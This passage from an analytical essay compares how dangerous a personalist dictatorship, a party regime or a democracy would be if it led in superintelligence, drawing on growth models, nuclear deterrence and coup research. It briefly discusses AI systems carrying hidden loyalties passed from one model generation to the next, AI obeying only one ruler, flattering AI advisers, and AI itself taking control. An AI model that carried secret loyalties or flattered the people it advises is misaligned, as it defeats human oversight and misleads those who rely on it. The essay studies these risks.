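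The few countries that could still do serious damage restrained the United States most. It never attacked Russia or China directly, and it put up with a hostile North Korea, whose artillery could hit Seoul even before the country had nuclear weapons. After the quick victory in Iraq, insurgents with rifles and roadside bombs killed thousands of American soldiers and made the occupation very expensive. A state whose superintelligence could disable other countries' nuclear weapons and police an occupied country with machines would face neither restraint, so it could probably go further than the United States did after 1991.

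## Judging a dictatorship that holds superintelligence

China is now the only dictatorship that could plausibly gain a lead in AI that no coalition could resist. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* reports that about 37 per cent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organizations and 32 per cent for American ones. China also received nearly 70 per cent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024–2025, although patent counts don't necessarily reflect impact. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the Chinese Communist Party, describes the United States as ahead and says any Chinese lead would probably be narrow.

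A narrow lead would not stop other states from balancing against a dictatorship, so anyone who thinks it could become irresistible has to explain how a small lead would grow.

### How a small lead could grow

Tom Davidson gives the fullest economic version of the argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He asks whether the leading country could gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate the world completely, without attacking anyone. His starting point is that AI able to do all human work would let a country turn output into more labour, and that labour into more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy got bigger. In his simplified model, a country's output after t years is

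Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the economy's starting output, and k sets how strongly size speeds up growth. The table uses invented numbers for two economies that do not trade. With k at 0.001, the larger one grows 6 per cent a year at first and the smaller one 4 per cent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
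| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16 | 1,500 | 111 | 93% |

Soon after year 16 the formula gives infinite output, so real growth can't follow it for long. It only shows how a modest lead could become an overwhelming one if growth accelerated this way. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect growth to accelerate significantly.

Other states can counter a leading state economically by trading with one another. Countries that trade freely grow together, so a leader with 25 per cent of world output would fall behind the other 75 per cent if they formed a bloc. Davidson concludes that the leader needs more than half of world output. The United States and its allies already have that much. He thinks China might reach it if it led in AI, especially if building superintelligence takes a massive industrial effort.

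Davidson is most troubled by the objection that followers can copy the leader. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. Companies in the leading country would also want to sell abroad. Davidson imagines American AI telling German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave the robots in Germany. To prevent this, a government would have to block its own companies' profitable sales. He doubts that the United States would do so, unless a small group had seized power there or the aim was to outgrow authoritarian countries.

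A dictatorship could probably meet that condition more easily than a democracy, because it can order its companies not to sell. But China would have fewer rich countries to bring into its bloc, so it would need a larger economy of its own.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replied that leaks and spying happen at human speed. If a country makes progress at 100 times the normal rate, it will make a century's worth of normal progress in the year a rival needs to steal and copy a design. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a summary of his RAND report, Tobias Sytsma writes that a follower who matches the leader's AI models may still have fewer data centres and use AI less widely across its economy.

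Whether other states could keep up by copying depends mostly on how quickly AI speeds up research, which nobody knows yet. If research speeds up gradually, they will have years to pool their resources.

### Disarming a nuclear power

An economic lead alone would not let a dictatorship impose its will on Russia or the United States, because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described three ways to escape nuclear retaliation. A state could destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, cut the communications that carry the order to fire, or shoot down the missiles that survived.

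They think each would be very hard even with much better AI. Seawater blocks radar, the search area runs to tens of millions of square miles, and the submarines are so quiet that they have collided with one another. Rivals could also add decoys. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if the government has been destroyed, so cutting communications might not prevent retaliation.

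The attacker also needs to succeed everywhere at the same moment. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 98 per cent chance of sinking each one, independently. The chance of sinking all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent, which leaves an 18 per cent chance that at least one escapes. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. To be 99 per cent sure of sinking all ten, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each, and it could not rehearse the attack.

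Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that nuclear weapons have been hard to counter more because of cost than because of physics. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million, stopping 10,000 missiles that cost a rival $10 billion would cost the defender $100 billion, even at one interceptor per missile. If AI did most of the engineering and cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would need only $1 billion. AI might also make it affordable to spot submarines' wakes with radar satellites and follow the submarines with underwater drones. Pimpale thinks this could happen by the mid-2030s.

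Rivals would see thousands of new satellites and interceptors going up, and could respond. Winter-Levy is more worried about a state that suddenly becomes much better at analysing intelligence it already collects, because its rivals might not notice. In both cases the danger depends on whether the leader's AI improves faster than rivals can adapt.

The type of dictatorship would probably matter most during this uncertain stage. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons. Some members of a party leadership might be willing to ask openly whether to believe such a system, but an unchecked ruler who had already chosen war might hear only that it was reliable.

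A dictatorship could also expand a great deal without disarming any nuclear power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a strategic monopoly, which would defeat nuclear deterrence, from subnuclear dominance. A state with subnuclear dominance might be able to wreck another country's power grid and communications in one cyberattack, or overwhelm its army with drones, without upsetting the nuclear balance. About 180 countries have no nuclear weapons. Some have a nuclear-armed ally, but the ally would have to risk its own cities to protect them. For the rest, balancing against a stronger state could fail well before any state achieved complete dominance.

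### Sabotaging the leader

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any AI project that threatens to give one country control over the others, rather than wait to see how that country would use it. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin by spying on the project, then have insiders or hackers secretly disrupt its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack the power plants or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Burying the data centres to protect them would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and could push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

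Their argument fits Robert Powell's condition for preventive war, which is easier to meet when an attack destroys less. If a quiet cyberattack would destroy only 2 per cent of what is at stake, the condition is met when the attacker expects the rival's chance of winning to rise by just over two percentage points. A state would therefore be tempted to sabotage its rival long before it was tempted to go to war, provided that the sabotage did not lead to war.

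But sabotage has to work and come in time. Stuxnet, the computer worm that Hendrycks and colleagues offer as a precedent, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them. Pimpale points out that once the lead is large, the leader will already have trained its most capable systems. Rivals would also find it harder to track a project's progress in a secretive dictatorship than in a country with a free press.

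Together these obstacles make a lead that ends all resistance less likely than one that leaves nuclear powers able to defend themselves. A lead that ends all resistance is still possible, particularly if AI begins to improve itself very quickly.

### Whether a party could still remove its leader

The threat of sabotage would also affect who controls the AI inside the leading state, because a government that fears spies has a good reason to give only a few people access to its best systems. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that officials could demand exclusive access on those grounds.

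Colleagues can remove a dictator only if other people cooperate. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) notes that dictators usually need an inner circle to stay in power, so its members are best placed to overthrow them. In 1964 Khrushchev's opponents, including the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, plotted for months. When Khrushchev flew back to Moscow to face them, his own guards would not have defended him. In October 1976, weeks after Mao's death, Hua Guofeng arrested Mao's widow and three of her allies with the help of the commander of the leadership's bodyguards.

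Suppose Khrushchev's guards, telephone exchange and secret police had been AI systems that obeyed only him. The plotters could not have won over the guards, and the systems would probably have reported their conversations. Davidson and colleagues call this kind of obedience singular loyalty. A ruler has to keep earning the support of human soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders. With enough machines built to obey only him, he would no longer need that support and could replace even the allies who had helped him. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same danger, with a dictator building a police force and army of drones and robots to suppress uprisings.

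Someone other than the leader might benefit. Davidson and colleagues also worry that the people who build an AI system could give it secret loyalties. Each generation of AI could then pass these loyalties on to the next, until systems in the army had them too. In a party regime, the head of the main AI project or of the security service might use this method to overthrow the whole politburo, and the country would still end up with one unchecked ruler.

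Party leaders can see this coming, however, and have strong reasons to prevent it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that militaries buy AI from several suppliers, that outsiders examine systems for hidden loyalties, and that no single person command enough military AI to stage a coup. They wrote these proposals for democracies but think many of the principles apply more widely. A politburo could give the army, the police and the party separate systems, or build weapons that need the approval of most of its members. Such a rule might hold better than the old arrangements did, because nobody could bribe or threaten the machines into breaking it.

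Communist parties have taken steps to protect themselves after one-man rule. Stalin's successors executed the head of the secret police and brought the service under party control. According to the LessWrong post *Beating China to ASI*, Deng Xiaoping introduced term limits, collective leadership and compulsory retirement ages after Mao, even though they arguably limited his own power. But China abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, when Xi Jinping wanted to stay in office.

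Those reforms came after the tyrant had died. To keep control of AI, a party would have to act while its leader was alive and taking over the systems himself. He could defend each step as a way to catch spies or save money, and the first colleague to object would be taking a serious risk. If he already chose who sat on the politburo, few of its members would object. This is a particular worry in China, where Xi Jinping had gained much of that power over appointments before such AI existed.

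A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, a LessWrong post from June 2026, suggested that the Communist Party could use AI to enforce party loyalty better than people can. Such AI could restrain the party's leader if it enforced the party's written rules, including those for replacing him, but it would help him escape his colleagues' control if it enforced devotion to him.

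*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes the idea that AI would make dictators secure. It argues that autonomous systems will develop in ways that no regime can predict, align with its values or punish, and that automation will leave a growing number of citizens unemployed and discontented. If that is right, a cautious dictator would keep human soldiers, and their commanders would remain a threat to him. But unemployed citizens could not threaten him with strikes, and the argument about unreliable machines is weaker if engineers learn to make AI obedient. If they don't, the AI itself might take control, and the type of dictatorship would no longer matter much.

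These estimates rest on reasoning rather than observation, so any number is a guess. A party leadership that can still remove its leader when superintelligence arrives seems to have about an even chance of keeping its checks on the leader. For China the chance is probably lower.

### Advice, fear and supporters

AI would also change the other reasons why unchecked rulers start more conflicts, most obviously bad information. An AI adviser doesn't fear prison, and it could read far more reports than Saddam's intelligence officers did. With such an adviser, Saddam might have learned that Israel was not about to strike Iraq, and Putin might have learned that Ukrainians would fight.

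The dictator would have to want an honest answer, though. A ruler who promoted flatterers would also choose which AI to use and how to train it, and engineers who feared him might build one that agreed with him. A flattering AI could mislead him more than a flattering general, because he might think it had no reason to lie.

Good advice can also favour war. A dictator with accurate forecasts would often learn that he was likely to lose if others could resist, but that he was almost certain to win if he had an overwhelming lead. The cautious ruler in the earlier examples stays at peace when the odds are even but gains from war when he has a 95 per cent chance of winning.

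Superintelligence might make some dictators less dangerous. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans argue that dictators refuse concessions because they could be killed or jailed if they lose power. If AI kept a dictator's guards from betraying him, he would have less to fear from looking weak and little need for a foreign quarrel to distract the public. If Debs and Goemans are right, he could then be easier to bargain with.

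Selectorate theory, which explains a leader's choices by how many supporters he needs, gives a less clear answer. A dictator who needs no supporters doesn't have to conquer an oilfield to pay them, but he also loses nothing if a war makes them poorer. His choices would then depend almost entirely on what he wants.

Technology could also make land less valuable to him. Davidson points out that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a state with a large lead could gain far more by collecting energy in space than by taking over its neighbours. That would weaken the economic motive for conquest, but it would not satisfy a ruler who wanted Ukraine or Taiwan because he believed it was rightfully part of his country.

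### How much the type of dictatorship would matter

Suppose that a personalist regime is r times as aggressive as a party regime whose checks still work. If the party regime keeps its checks with probability q, and otherwise becomes just as aggressive as the personalist one, its expected aggression is q + (1 − q)r. The ratio between the two regimes is then

r / (q + (1 − q)r)

The statistical estimates of r for bosses compared with machines range from about 1.6 to about 3. If r is 3 and q is 0.5, the party regime's expected aggression is 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so the ratio falls from 3 to 1.5.

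| Chance that the party regime keeps its checks | Ratio if r = 3 | Ratio if r = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

However large r is, the ratio can't go above 1 / (1 − q), where q is the chance of keeping the checks. When q is 0.5, that limit is 2. Even if personalist rulers were a hundred times as aggressive, a party regime with an even chance of becoming personalist would be at least half as dangerous on average as a personalist one.

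This problem grows over time, because a party that has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing its checks has only a 36 per cent chance of still having them after 20 years (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). If r is 3, the ratio in the twentieth year would be about 1.3. If a lead in superintelligence lasted for decades, the kind of dictatorship that first held it might matter for only part of that time.

The calculation's most serious omission is the ruler's aims. The value of r comes from a world in which dictators expected resistance. An overwhelming lead could raise or lower it, depending on whether fear of defeat or desire for gains explains the difference it measures. Aims also vary widely within each type of dictatorship. A personalist ruler who cared only about staying in power at home could be less dangerous than a politburo united in wanting to recover lost territory.

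A party leader who escapes his colleagues' control may also behave differently from rulers who took power by violence. The formula treats them the same, so it may overstate how aggressive he would become.

Another problem is that r measures disputes, not conquests, and an overwhelmingly strong state may take land without any recorded dispute.

Even a correct odds ratio for conquest would tell us little if nearly every dictatorship expanded. If a party regime with such a lead had a 10 per cent chance of trying to dominate its neighbours, tripling the odds would raise the chance to 25 per cent. If that chance was already 90 per cent, tripling the odds would raise it only to about 96 per cent. The danger to the neighbours would then depend much more on the party regime's high starting chance than on the type of dictatorship.

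Regime type could also affect who gets the lead in AI. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) argues that military AI works best in organizations with settled rules and procedures. A ruler who keeps his army weak and divided to prevent coups would find it hard to use. The paper was written when AI needed far more human support, and superintelligence might manage without that support. But the argument is a reason to expect that a party regime, or a personalist regime that was recently a party regime, would reach superintelligence before a ruler like Saddam.

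### A democracy with the same lead

A democracy could avoid resistance more easily, at least from other democracies. The United States and its allies could form a bloc with more than half of world output, and many governments would rather join it than oppose it. Dictatorships would still have reason to fear it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect China to try to stop an American project aimed at a strategic monopoly, and the United States to act against a Chinese one.

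AI also threatens the checks on power within a democracy. Davidson and colleagues describe a popular president who fills the government with AI systems that put his orders first, even as the press objects and officials resign in protest. They think an elected leader, a general or the head of an AI company could seize power this way even in a long-established democracy. A coup in the country that led in AI might give the coup's leaders control of the rest of the world.

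Voters might also suffer less from war. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) that replacing soldiers with machines makes it politically easier to start a war, because fewer people die. American voters turned against the Iraq war as it dragged on and the deaths and expense grew, but they might never reach that point in a war fought by machines. The computer scientist David Duvenaud goes further in an interview with Robert Wiblin, arguing that Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them. If AI can do all the work more cheaply, citizens lose that leverage, even if they can still vote.

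The same formula allows a rough comparison between a democracy and a party regime. Suppose that both are equally aggressive while their checks work, as Weeks's estimates suggest, and that either would become three times as aggressive without them. If the democracy has an 80 per cent chance of keeping its checks, its expected aggression is 0.8 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, against 2 for a party regime with an even chance. The whole difference comes from how likely the checks are to last. A democracy's checks will probably last longer, because a leader would have to overcome the courts, elections, a free press and competing companies, not just one of them. But 80 per cent is also a guess, and a democracy whose president already controlled the courts and the army would deserve a lower figure.

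### Who thinks the type matters

People who work on AI often say it matters which government leads, but they are usually comparing democracies with dictatorships. The critical essay *China Derangement Syndrome* collects examples. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, contrasts an American-led future with one in which authoritarian governments use AI to "cement and expand their power". The investor Marc Andreessen wants the United States to win so that China's vision doesn't displace the American way of life. Neither statement distinguishes rule by a party leadership from rule by one person.

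Others doubt even the broader claim. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, written by someone who is neither American nor Chinese, asks why a foreigner should expect to live better under American AI than under Chinese AI, and suggests that many people simply assume it. The question is fair, because how often a state starts disputes is weak evidence of how it would treat the people it came to rule.

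Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in Lawfare that whether advanced AI breaks nuclear deterrence matters more than who builds the AI. This is convincing for the nuclear powers, because a dictator who still has to fear retaliation can't do whatever he likes to them. It is less convincing for countries that have neither nuclear weapons nor a reliable ally with them, because a strong state could threaten those countries whether or not deterrence holds.

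*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) suggests that future AI systems may live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen human would. Someone who seized control of the world would not be a random choice, since power tends to go to people who want it badly. If AI does remove everyone who could restrain a leader, his character will matter more than the type of regime he leads. Weeks's argument about the sort of men who win absolute power will then matter more than her argument about who can punish them.
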